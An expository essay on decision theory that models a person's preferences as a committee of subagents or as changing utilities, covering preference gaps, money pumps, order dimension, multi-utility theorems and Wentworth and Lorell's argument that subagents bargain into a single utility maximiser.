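# Modelling human preferences as a committee of subagents with fixed or changing utilities

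## What does it mean to model a person as a committee?

Economists and decision theorists usually represent a person by a single utility function: a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that the person always picks the available outcome with the highest one. People often choose in ways that no such function can reproduce. Two families of models try to do better. A fixed-committee model represents a person by several subagents, each with its own complete preferences and an unchanging utility function, plus a rule for combining them. A changing-preference model gives the person one set of preferences at a time and lets those preferences differ between times, states or contexts. (A subagent is a component of a model. Whether it is also a part of the mind is a separate question.)

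Suppose Ingrid has a job offer from a bank. A museum then offers her a job with lower pay and much more interesting work, and she decides to keep the bank's offer. If the museum's offer had come first, she would have kept that one instead. In January she decides to put $300 a month into a pension from March, but when March comes she spends the money on a weekend away, though she has learned nothing new about pensions or her finances. She picks the cheaper of two health plans when she is in the personnel office, but the one with wider cover when she reads the same two leaflets at her sister's kitchen table.

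Experimenters can produce shifts like the last one at will. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, review an experiment in which Amos Tversky and colleagues described two programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them, 48% chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. If each person has one ranking and reports it, the results of the two procedures should agree.

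### Preferences and utility

$A \succeq B$ means that Ingrid finds A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A, written $A \succ B$, when $A \succeq B$ holds and $B \succeq A$ does not. She is indifferent, written $A \sim B$, when both hold. Her preferences are complete if at least one of $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq A$ holds for every pair of options. They are transitive if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$ together always imply $A \succeq C$. For a finite set of options, a utility function can represent her preferences exactly when both conditions hold. She can then rank the options from worst to best, give tied options the same place, and number the places in increasing order, though so far only the order of the numbers is meaningful.

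How plausible completeness is depends on what a preference is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes two readings. Many economists identify preference with choice. Completeness then holds automatically, since Ingrid has to end up with something. On this reading, she prefers the bank when she holds the bank's offer and the museum when she holds the museum's, so her preferences depend on her situation. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and Ingrid may not have made one about every pair. She may then have no preference between the jobs and still keep whichever offer she holds.

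Most choices involve risk, and there the order of the outcomes is too little to go on. A lottery gives outcome $O_k$ with probability $p_k$, and its expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\, u(O_k)$$

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences over lotteries fit this formula. They added two conditions, continuity and independence, to completeness and transitivity. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that if she finds B at least as good as A, she still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third option into both. By their theorem, a person meets all four conditions if and only if she chooses as if she had put a number on each outcome and always took the lottery with the highest average.

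The theorem also gives a way to measure the numbers. In the encyclopedia's example, someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds a trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is then 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 on a scale where they are 1 and 5. Both scales are equally correct, because the zero point and the unit are free choices. This matters for committees because it leaves no built-in way to convert one subagent's points into another's.

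The theorem also doesn't require a person's utility function to stay the same over time. Ingrid could satisfy all four conditions in January and again in March, with a different utility function each time.

### A gap is not a tie

Suppose the bank adds one dollar to its salary. If Ingrid was indifferent between the bank and museum jobs, she should now prefer the bank's offer by transitivity, since it is better than the old one, which was exactly as good as the museum's. If she still prefers neither, there was a preference gap between the original offers, meaning that she neither preferred one to the other nor considered them equally good. Preferences with at least one such gap are incomplete.

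The test has a long history in philosophy. *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) describes a woman named Kay who cannot rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month course in oil painting. She still cannot rank them if the holiday is extended to seven days, although she would rather have seven days than six. Joseph Raz's version, which appears in the same encyclopedia's *Incommensurable Values*, is closer to Ingrid's. It involves a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career still would not be the better choice.

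Ingrid might not notice one extra dollar on a bank salary, so what looks like a gap in her preferences could be a failure to notice. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can between one and three. We can address this problem by raising the sum until she would clearly prefer the bank's offer with the extra money to the same offer without it. If an extra $500 a year pleases her but still doesn't settle the choice between bank and museum, inattention is no longer a good explanation. An extra $40,000 might well settle it, since a gap that persists after a small raise need not persist after a large one.

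### Two meanings of "Pareto"

We can now model Ingrid as a committee. Her pay subagent ranks jobs by salary, and her interest subagent ranks them by how much the work interests her. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Offer | Pay subagent | Interest subagent | Weighted sum (0.5 and 0.5) | Weighted sum (0.6 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Bank plus one dollar | 9.001 | 4 | 6.5005 | 7.0006 |
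| Museum | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one subagent better off and none worse off. Writers on subagents use the idea in two ways, often without distinguishing them.

One way to use the committee is with a unanimity rule, which allows a change from the current state only if it is a Pareto improvement. If Ingrid is at the bank, she stays because the pay subagent would lose four points from a move to the museum. If she is at the museum, she stays because the interest subagent would lose four points from a move to the bank, and the extra dollar does nothing for that subagent. The rule reproduces both refusals and the result of the dollar test without ranking either job above the other.

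The unanimity rule also needs a current state to fall back on. A closely related rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, does not. It represents incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions and rules out an option only if some alternative is at least as good on every function and better on at least one. If Ingrid were unemployed and had both offers, this rule would let her take either job, but the unanimity rule couldn't guide her choice until she held one of them.

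The other use concerns whole plans. A policy specifies what to do in every situation that might arise, and it is Pareto-optimal if no available policy is better for one subagent without being worse for another. There are usually many such policies, which together form the Pareto frontier, and Ingrid has to choose one to act on. A common way to choose is to give each subagent a weight and maximise the weighted sum of their utilities. If all the weights are positive, the policy with the highest sum is always on the frontier, because any policy that was better for one subagent and worse for none would have a higher sum.

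But once the weights are fixed, the weighted sum is itself a single utility function, so the gap in Ingrid's preferences disappears. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, she takes the bank job whichever offer she held first. At equal weights the jobs tie at 6.5 and the extra dollar breaks the tie, as it would for anyone indifferent between them. The claim that a person is "a committee that chooses Pareto-optimally" is therefore ambiguous. She may have incomplete preferences if the committee follows the unanimity rule, but if it maximises a fixed weighted sum, an observer cannot tell her from an ordinary utility maximiser.

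### Money pumps and plans

The classic argument for having preferences that fit a utility function is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave her worse off than she could have been. In Gustafsson's example, a professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, and the associate one to an assistant one at $6,000, because in each case the extra prestige means only slightly lower pay. But she prefers the assistant post to the full one, because there the difference in pay is large. She starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the associate post, and $20 to get the full professorship back. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

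The professor looks at each offer as if it were the last. If she knew the whole series in advance, she would see that taking the associate post only leads to paying for her old contract, and she would stop at the assistant post. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first offers to leave for a small fee. If she refuses, he offers the associate post in exchange for her full professorship, and if she refuses that too, he offers the assistant post. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the assistant post. The middle offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and she would take the associate post. That makes the opening offer a choice between the associate post and her present contract minus the fee. She pays the fee, so foresight alone does not protect someone with cyclic preferences from paying to keep what she already has.

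Gaps are different because they don't force Ingrid to lose money. If she treats a gap as permission to take either side, she could swap the improved bank offer for the museum's, then the museum's for the original bank offer, and end up a dollar worse off. Under the unanimity rule, she makes neither swap. Every swap the rule allows raises at least one subagent's utility and lowers none, so no series of them can bring her back to where she started minus a dollar. Gustafsson still argues that rationality requires completeness, using a longer series of offers in which a cautious, forward-looking person with a gap pays for something she could have kept. A defender of the unanimity rule can reject his premise that someone facing a gap may rationally go either way.

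Someone who looks ahead has to decide what to do about their own later choices, which is Ingrid's trouble with the pension. Her behaviour is time-inconsistent because in March she rejects a plan she preferred in January, although she has learned nothing new. Suppose her first choice in January is to keep the money in her account and transfer it by hand in March. Her second choice is a payroll deduction that she cannot undo, with a $10 fee, and her last is to spend the money. In March, with the money still in her account, she would rather spend it than transfer it.

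If Ingrid chooses naively, she picks the plan that looks best, which is to make the transfer by hand, and then plans afresh in March. She spends the money and gets the result she liked least in January. If she is sophisticated, she predicts this, rules out the transfer by hand because she would not carry it out, and signs up for the deduction. Ulysses does the same when he has his crew tie him to the mast before the sirens' song can change his mind. This works, but it costs Ingrid $10, and Ulysses has to endure the discomfort of the ropes. If Ingrid is resolute, she makes the transfer in March because that was the plan, and pays no fee.

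Resolute choice gives the best result judged by the agent's January preferences, but philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have all defended some form of it, arguing that a rational agent takes her plans seriously. Critics usually object that acting in March against everything she prefers in March would "defy the very notion of preference", as the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory puts it. If she cares about keeping her word to herself, her March preferences should already include that concern. Gustafsson adds that if adopting the plan changes what she prefers, she escapes exploitation only by giving up her original preferences, which does little to defend them. An agent whose preferences change in this way is also a small changing-preference model.

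### The two models side by side

A fixed-committee model is a list of utility functions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and a rule for combining them. A changing-preference model is a single utility function $u(x; t, s, c)$ over outcomes $x$, and the person's ranking of outcomes may change with the time $t$, her state $s$ and the context $c$.

| What Ingrid does | Fixed-committee model | Changing-preference model |
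|---|---|---|
| Declines to swap either job for the other | The pay subagent blocks one swap and the interest subagent blocks the other | Her ranking of the jobs depends on which offer she holds |
| Plans to save, then spends | A saving subagent and a spending subagent keep their utilities, but the spending subagent has more weight in March | Her January utility function puts saving first, her March function spending |
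| Picks different health plans at work and at her sister's | The setting alters how much each subagent counts | The setting is an input to her utility function |

The committee model explains the job offers more neatly, since it needs only two vetoes. The pension is harder to explain this way. If saving is the current plan and the saving subagent has a veto, the unanimity rule keeps Ingrid saving in March. To get her to spend, the modeller has to let the weights change or give control to one subagent at a time, and either way something inside the "fixed" model is changing. The changing-preference model fits all three rows easily, perhaps too easily. The modeller can choose any function for each time, state and context, so the model can fit almost any behaviour and predicts little until someone specifies how the preferences change.

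The present debate goes back to Kaj Sotala and John Wentworth in 2019. Sotala's *Sequence introduction* (2019), which opened a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, called the idea of a person as one goal-directed agent a "leaky abstraction" and attributed procrastination to disagreement among subagents. Sotala also allows a more passive reading, in which the subagents are different sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time. A committee of that sort is already close to a person with changing preferences. Wentworth used the theory of choice to argue that a committee under the unanimity rule can represent preferences with gaps as long as they contain no cycles.

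## How can fixed utilities represent preferences with gaps?

Wentworth's argument starts with an example about pizza. Suppose Ingrid can have plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, or a pizza with both toppings. She prefers any topping to none and both toppings to one. If she has either the pepperoni or the mushroom pizza, she won't swap it for the other. In the graph below, each arrow runs from a pizza to one she prefers.

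```
          pepperoni
         ↗         ↘
    plain           both
         ↘         ↗
          mushroom
```

Ingrid prefers one pizza to another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the second to the first, so the graph doesn't need a separate arrow to show that she prefers both toppings to none. The graph is acyclic, meaning that no path leads from a pizza back to itself. Ingrid has a preference gap between pepperoni and mushroom because no path joins them in either direction.

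Two subagents can reproduce all of this. The pepperoni subagent assigns a utility of 1 to any pizza with pepperoni and 0 to any without, and the mushroom subagent does the same for mushrooms.

| Swap | Pepperoni subagent | Mushroom subagent | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain to pepperoni | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0 | Allows |
| Plain to mushroom | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 | Allows |
| Pepperoni to both | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Allows |
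| Mushroom to both | 0 to 1 | 1 to 1 | Allows |
| Plain to both | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Allows |
| Pepperoni to mushroom | 1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | Blocks |
| Mushroom to pepperoni | 0 to 1 | 1 to 0 | Blocks |

The rule also blocks the first five swaps in reverse, because any subagent that gained from the original swap would lose from the reverse. It therefore allows exactly the swaps Ingrid would make. It doesn't determine which pizza she picks if she has the plain one and someone offers her pepperoni or mushroom. The rule allows both swaps, and she will keep whichever pizza she took, so her later choices depend on her history.

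### Filling the gap with a guess

A modeller who wants a single utility function can still partly represent these preferences by topological sorting. The modeller picks a pizza that no remaining pizza points to, gives it the next number, removes it and repeats. Plain gets 0. Pepperoni and mushroom then both qualify, so the modeller has to pick one arbitrarily. If it's pepperoni, pepperoni gets 1, mushroom 2 and the pizza with both toppings 3. Wentworth calls the result a weak utility function. Whenever Ingrid prefers one pizza to another, the preferred one has the higher number, but a higher number doesn't always mean that she prefers that pizza.

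The sorted list is a completion of her preferences, meaning a complete ranking that keeps all the preferences she has and fills the gaps. If we treat it as an ordinary utility function, it predicts that she will trade pepperoni for mushroom, but she won't. Swapping the two pizzas' numbers predicts the opposite trade, which she won't make either. Giving both pizzas the same number turns the gap into a tie, which predicts that she will trade pepperoni for a slightly better mushroom pizza, but she won't do that.

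Sometimes the guess is reasonable because the gap is only in the modeller's knowledge. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that keep every ranking that fits a person's answers so far and report a preference only where all those rankings agree. Suppose someone has said only that she prefers an option scoring (0, 0, 2) on three criteria to one scoring (0, 4, 0). If criteria on which two options tie don't affect her preference, she must also prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). Her preference between (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2) is still unknown, and another question might settle it.

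Other gaps remain no matter how many questions are asked. In another of their examples, one option counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria and doesn't trail by two or more points on any. The option (1, 1, 0) does better than (0, 0, 2) on two criteria but trails by two points on the third, while (0, 0, 2) does better on only one. Neither counts as at least as good as the other, even though the rule is fully specified.

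Offering Ingrid swaps in both directions helps distinguish these cases. If she has a hidden preference and swapping is no trouble, she should accept one of them, whereas a committee with two vetoes refuses both. Wentworth later came to doubt that such a committee would leave its gaps open. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that its members will tend to make agreements that close them.

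### Why a committee always exists

The pizza committee was easy to find because there was one subagent for each topping. Wentworth's general claim is that some committee can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options, and the proof comes from order theory. A partial order is a transitive ranking that may leave pairs unranked but has no cycles. (We can treat tied options as a single option.)

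Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, proved that every partial order has a completion. Take two unranked options, A and B, and put B above A. By transitivity, B and everything above it must now go above A and everything below it. This could cause a contradiction only if some option Y, at or above B, already ranked at or below some option X, at or below A. But then the old ranking would contain

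$$B \preceq Y \preceq X \preceq A,$$

and B would already have ranked below A. The step is therefore safe, and repeating it fills every gap. We could equally have put A above B, so for each gap there is a completion that fills it one way and another that fills it the other way. With infinitely many options the proof also needs a form of the axiom of choice. Zeller and Stevens (2025), in *Order Extension and Szpilrajn’s Theorem*, give a computer-checked proof of a more general version that allows ties.

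Completions can serve as committee members. For each gap between two options, Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, took two completions that rank the options in opposite orders. They then kept only the rankings on which all the completions agree. This recovers exactly the original order, because every completion contains the original preferences and at least two disagree about each gap. We can therefore represent the original preferences under the unanimity rule by making each completion a subagent and setting each option's utility to its position in that completion, counting up from the worst.

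Ingrid's pizza preferences have two completions without ties, which give a second committee, made up of subagents A and B.

| Pizza | Pepperoni subagent | Mushroom subagent | Subagent A | Subagent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Subagents A and B like both toppings and disagree only about which is better, while the pepperoni and mushroom subagents each care about only one topping. The two committees still allow exactly the same swaps, so we couldn't tell from a full record of Ingrid's swaps whether she has a subagent that is indifferent to mushrooms.

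An even cruder construction works for any transitive preferences, whether the set of options is finite or infinite. It has one subagent for each option $x$, which assigns utility 1 to everything at least as good as $x$ and 0 to everything else. If $y$ is at least as good as $z$, every subagent that assigns 1 to $z$ also assigns 1 to $y$, so none loses by a move from $z$ to $y$. If $y$ is not at least as good as $z$, the subagent for $z$ blocks the move, because its utility would fall from 1 to 0. Since transitivity alone guarantees that such a committee exists, its existence is weak evidence about how someone's mind works.

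### How many members?

A committee can usually represent the preferences with fewer than two completions per gap. Dushnik and Miller defined the dimension of an order as the smallest number of complete rankings whose shared comparisons are exactly those in the order. This dimension is the size of the smallest committee. Preferences without gaps can be represented by one member, and preferences with a single gap require two.

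Preferences with many gaps may need only two subagents. Someone who can't rank any two of a hundred novels has 4,950 gaps, but two subagents can represent them all if one ranks the novels in any order and the other ranks them in reverse. Dushnik and Miller proved that two subagents are enough exactly when a second partial order can rank all the unranked pairs and no others. One subagent then fills the gaps according to that order, and the other fills them in reverse.

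For an order that needs three, add olives to the menu and consider only the pizzas with one or two toppings. Suppose Ingrid likes an extra topping but won't give up one she has. She prefers pepperoni and mushroom to pepperoni alone, for instance, but won't swap pepperoni for mushroom and olives. Some subagent has to block that swap. Could the same subagent also block the swap from mushroom to pepperoni and olives? Write P, M and O for the toppings. Its utilities would have to satisfy

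$$u(P) > u(MO) \ge u(M) > u(PO) \ge u(P).$$

The strict inequalities come from the two vetoes, and the others hold because no subagent may object to an extra topping. If one subagent cast both vetoes, the chain would put $u(P)$ above itself, so the vetoes need different subagents. The same argument applies to the swap from olives to pepperoni and mushroom, so the committee needs at least three subagents. Three are enough, since one subagent for each topping reproduces all her preferences.

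Dushnik and Miller used this construction to show that orders of every dimension exist, including infinite ones. With $n$ toppings, where $n$ is at least three, representing the preferences among the pizzas with one topping and those with all but one takes a committee of $n$ members. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Dimension of a partially ordered set* gives an upper bound proved by T. Hiraguchi. The dimension never exceeds the size of the largest set in which no two options are ranked against each other. This bound equals the dimension for the six pizzas, where both are three, but is far too high for the hundred novels. Deciding whether three members are enough is NP-complete, so no known method does it in time that grows only polynomially with the number of options.

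A small committee is most plausible when a few features account for most of what the person wants. Twenty toppings can be combined into more than a million pizzas, but twenty subagents can represent a simple liking for each topping. Preferences over a million options without such structure could require a far larger committee, which would be an implausible description of a person.

### What no committee can represent

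No committee of any size can have the professor's cyclic preferences (full professorship over associate, associate over assistant, assistant over full) under the unanimity rule. Every swap the rule allows raises at least one subagent's utility and lowers none, so no series of swaps can lead back to the starting point.

Under majority voting, three subagents would be enough to produce the professor's cycle. One ranks the posts full, associate, assistant; another ranks them associate, assistant, full; and the third ranks them assistant, full, associate. Each of the professor's preferences then wins by two votes to one. Cycles are therefore ruled out by the unanimity rule rather than by having several subagents.

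The rule can also fail for acyclic choices if we record only single swaps. Suppose Ingrid would swap plain for pepperoni, and pepperoni for both toppings, but refuses to swap plain directly for both. No committee with fixed utilities fits these choices, because if no member loses at either step, no member loses overall, and the committee would accept the direct swap. Wentworth avoids the problem by counting a path of arrows as a preference. This makes preferences transitive by definition, and an experimenter would have to check whether real people's choices are transitive.

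### Adding risk

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people whose preferences have gaps. Aumann describes someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if those chances are reversed. This person can't say exactly which chances would make the two options equally good. Aumann represented such preferences by a single function whose expected value is higher for $p$ than for $q$ whenever the person prefers $p$. As with weak utility, the expected value can also be higher for $p$ when the person doesn't prefer $p$. Aumann (1964) reported that one of the theorems was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if the continuity assumption is stronger.

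A set of utility functions can represent the gaps themselves. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, lists the axioms, which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's without completeness. Preferences must be transitive, and every lottery must be at least as good as itself (reflexivity). The exact forms of the other two axioms are:

- Independence: for every lottery $r$ and every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, $p \succeq q$ exactly when $\lambda p + (1-\lambda) r \succeq \lambda q + (1-\lambda) r$.
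- Continuity: for all lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$, the values of $\lambda$ for which $p \succeq \lambda q + (1-\lambda) r$ form a closed set, and so do those for which $\lambda q + (1-\lambda) r \succeq p$.

With finitely many outcomes, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a set $U$ of utility functions such that

$$p \succeq q \iff \sum_z p(z)\,u(z) \ge \sum_z q(z)\,u(z) \quad \text{for every } u \in U.$$

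The idea behind the proof is geometric. By independence, whether a change from $q$ to $p$ is acceptable depends only on its direction. If two directions are acceptable, any combination of them with positive weights is too, so the acceptable directions form a convex cone. By continuity, the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space contains the directions in which one utility function doesn't fall, and these functions make up the committee.

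A committee of two can represent the preferences of Aumann's cocoa drinker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both members assign coffee a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1, but one assigns cocoa 0.4 and the other 0.6. Both value a lottery between coffee and tea at its probability of giving tea. They agree on cocoa if that probability is at most 40% and on the lottery if it is at least 60%. In between they disagree, which leaves a gap in the committee's preferences. Cocoa therefore has a range on the utility scale rather than an exact place like Bangkok's in the last section.

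Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the representation for a compact metric space of prizes, which could be finite or contain every sum of money from $0 to $1 million. They used a stronger continuity condition, and Danan notes that the axioms above are generally not sufficient in infinite dimensions. Leonetti (2025) showed that a characterisation for countably many outcomes fails for uncountably many, which answered a question Dubra and colleagues had left open.

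### What lotteries reveal about the committee

Dubra and colleagues also showed that $U$ is unique in the sense that the preferences determine the largest possible committee, which contains every subagent that never objects to a change the person accepts. The preferences don't determine the individual members of $U$, partly because each subagent's zero point and unit are free choices. We can also add a subagent that values cocoa at 0.5 without changing the preferences, because its utilities are the average of the other two's, so it never objects when they both agree. Two sets represent the same preferences if taking positive multiples, adding constants, summing and taking limits generates the same largest committee from each.

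Lotteries can therefore distinguish between committees that agree about all the sure options. Suppose Ingrid has the pepperoni pizza and can swap it for a 70% chance of both toppings and a 30% chance of plain. The pepperoni subagent blocks the swap because its expected utility would drop from 1 to 0.7. Subagents A and B approve because the lottery is worth 2.1 to each of them, while the pepperoni pizza is worth 2 to A and 1 to B. If Ingrid accepts, the topping committee does not represent her preferences. But no set of choices under the unanimity rule would reveal how much weight each subagent has, because the rule never compares one subagent's gain with another's loss.

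Preferences over risky options can also require a committee of infinitely many subagents, even when there are only a few outcomes. With four outcomes, the acceptable directions can form a round cone, which no finite number of flat cuts can produce.

Gorno (2017) proved in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* that we can always choose $U$ so that every member's expected utility rises whenever the person strictly prefers a change. Neither topping subagent meets this condition, because each is indifferent to the other's topping. We could give the pepperoni subagent a slight liking for mushrooms, but it would then accept a tiny risk of losing its pepperoni for a large enough chance of mushrooms, a trade that Ingrid's original committee forbids. To keep her preferences exactly the same, we need an infinite sequence of subagents whose liking for the other topping gets smaller from one subagent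 to the next, approaching zero.

### Uncertainty about the world

In all of these lotteries the probabilities are given. Wentworth conjectured in 2019 that a committee of Bayesian utility maximisers can represent any system that acts under uncertainty without throwing away resources, even if its choices depend on its past, and called this a wide-open problem. A Bayesian subagent has its own probabilities as well as its own utilities. If an option $f$ gives outcome $z$ with probability $f_s(z)$ when the world is in state $s$, the subagent values it at

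$$\sum_s \pi(s) \sum_z f_s(z)\,u(z),$$

where $\pi(s)$ is its probability for that state.

Economists had already worked out much of the representation. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, dropped completeness from Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's standard axioms for such options. The result is a convex set of functions, each of which may value the same outcome differently in different states. At least one function must split into a probability and a utility, like $\pi$ and $u$ above, but the others need not, so the set isn't yet a committee of Bayesians. To get one, Nau had to strengthen the axiom that tastes don't depend on the state. Karni and Galaabaatar (2012), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, also give axioms for sets of utility functions under both known and unknown probabilities.

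A gap can come from beliefs as well as tastes, a distinction Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012) draw in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*. Suppose the bank job is worth 6 to Ingrid, and the museum job is worth 10 if the museum keeps its funding and nothing if it doesn't. If one subagent puts the chance of funding at 50% and another at 70%, they value the museum job at 5 and 7, so they disagree about which job is better. They would also disagree if both put the chance at 60% but valued a funded museum job at 8 and 12, which gives expected values of 4.8 and 7.2. News about the funding could close the first gap by bringing their probabilities together, but it could close the second only by raising or lowering the probability enough that both prefer the same job.

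The economists' theorems leave much of Wentworth's conjecture open. They assume independence and continuity, whereas Wentworth wanted to derive the committee from the fact that a system doesn't waste resources. They also describe preferences at a single moment, while the conjecture is about a system whose choices depend on how it reached its present state.

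## Does a committee with vetoes pass up gains?

Wentworth's conjecture was about systems that don't throw away resources, and a committee with vetoes seemed to be one, but by 2023 he had changed his mind. Suppose Ingrid works at the bank and knows that if she moves to the museum, the bank will offer to take her back for $500 a year more than she earns now. Neither subagent objects to the better-paid bank job. But under the unanimity rule the pay subagent blocks the move to the museum, and the interest subagent would block the move back. She therefore never gets the raise, even though nobody can drain her of money by offering swaps.

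Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, persuaded Wentworth that capable committee members would make a deal rather than pass up gains. *Why Not Subagents?* develops this argument and concludes that a committee of utility maximisers has an incentive to turn itself into a single utility maximiser.

### A contract between two members

The example involves the post's two authors, who have to share a pizza.

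| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. David likes anchovy better than either and John likes it less than either, so the committee has a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two. Wentworth and Lorell then assume that:

- each member wants the highest expected utility;
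- offers arrive at random, each to replace whatever pizza they have with another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one;
- before the first offer, the members can make a binding agreement to give up some of their vetoes, and can let chance decide which ones;
- they have the same beliefs about which offers will come.

Leaving out cheese and sausage makes it easier to see how much a deal could be worth. Suppose David and John start with mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni, each equally likely, and then get one offer, drawn the same way. With both vetoes in place, they swap only from mushroom to pepperoni, which happens one time in nine. Now suppose John agrees to swap from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David agrees to swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

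| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2/9 | 4/9 | 3/9 | 19/9 | 19/9 |
| Both give up one veto | 1/9 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 20/9 | 20/9 |

Each of the new swaps happens one time in nine, so anchovy is as likely as before. The contract only shifts some probability from mushroom to pepperoni. Any two members who both prefer pepperoni to mushroom would gain from that, whatever their exact utilities.

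The deal works less well if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose the probabilities are 1/2 for a pepperoni offer and 1/4 each for mushroom and anchovy.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2/12 | 6/12 | 4/12 | 26/12 | 26/12 |
| Both give up one veto | 1/12 | 8/12 | 3/12 | 26/12 | 29/12 |
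| John gives up his, and a coin decides whether David does | 1/12 | 7/12 | 4/12 | 27/12 | 27/12 |

David now loses anchovy twice as often as he gains it, and the simple contract doesn't benefit him. If pepperoni offers were three times as likely as each of the others, signing would leave him worse off. A coin toss solves the problem by halving how often he has to give up anchovy. The chance of anchovy returns to 4/12, and both members gain again.

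### Which gaps are costly?

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if there are three options A, B and C such that the committee prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. Ingrid's preferences over jobs are also strongly incomplete, with the bank as A, the bank plus one dollar as B and the museum as C. Her preferences over the earlier menu of plain, pepperoni, mushroom and both toppings aren't, because the only two pizzas she can't rank are pepperoni and mushroom, and she prefers both to plain and the one with both toppings to either. Adding a slightly better mushroom pizza to that menu would make her preferences strongly incomplete.

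Whenever such a triple exists and the relevant offers can occur, the members can find a balanced contract. They agree to accept C for A with probability $p$, and B for C with probability $q$. Raising $p$ makes C more common, and raising $q$ makes it rarer. If setting both probabilities to 1 makes C more common than it was originally, they keep $q$ at 1 and lower $p$. C would be rarer than originally at $p = 0$, so some value of $p$ in between leaves it unchanged. If setting both to 1 makes C rarer, they keep $p$ at 1 and lower $q$ instead. Either way, some probability moves from A to B.

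If there is no such triple, a utility function can represent the preferences. Suppose the committee has no preference between $x$ and $y$, or between $y$ and $z$. Then it has none between $x$ and $z$, because otherwise they would form a triple with $y$. So the options fall into groups, with no preferences inside a group. Suppose the committee prefers $s$ in one group to $t$ in another, and let $s'$ be any other option in the first group. The committee must rank $s'$ against $t$, or $s$, $t$ and $s'$ would form a triple. It can't prefer $t$ to $s'$, because by transitivity it would then prefer $s$ to $s'$, and they are in the same group. So it prefers $s'$ to $t$. The same reasoning applies to every other option in $t$'s group, so the groups have a complete order, and we can use each group's place in that order as the utility of its members.

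This utility maximiser is slightly unusual, since it may refuse to swap between two options with the same utility. Wentworth and Lorell point out that an ordinary one would also refuse if trading had a small cost. They conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. As long as a triple remains, the members have a reason to sign another contract, and they stop only when a utility function fits the committee's preferences. The resulting utility function depends on how they bargain.

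### Vetoes as a prisoner's dilemma

A contract needs some way to bind its signers. Suppose David and John are equally likely to get a pepperoni or an anchovy pizza, and someone then offers to swap it for the other kind plus a dollar. The dollar is worth 0.2 points to each of them. David wants to veto the swap if they have anchovy, and John wants to veto it if they have pepperoni. The table gives David's expected utility first, then John's.

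| | John gives up his veto | John keeps his veto |
|---|---|---|
| David gives up his veto | 2.7, 2.2 | 2.1, 3.1 |
| David keeps his veto | 3.1, 1.1 | 2.5, 2.0 |

David and John each do better by keeping their veto, whatever the other does. But both do better if both give up their vetoes, because the odds of each pizza stay the same and they also get a dollar. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if they choose once and separately, they will turn the dollar down. To get it, they need an enforceable agreement, repeated dealings, or enough insight into each other that each can cooperate only if the other does. Subagents of one person may find this easier than strangers would, since they deal with each other constantly.

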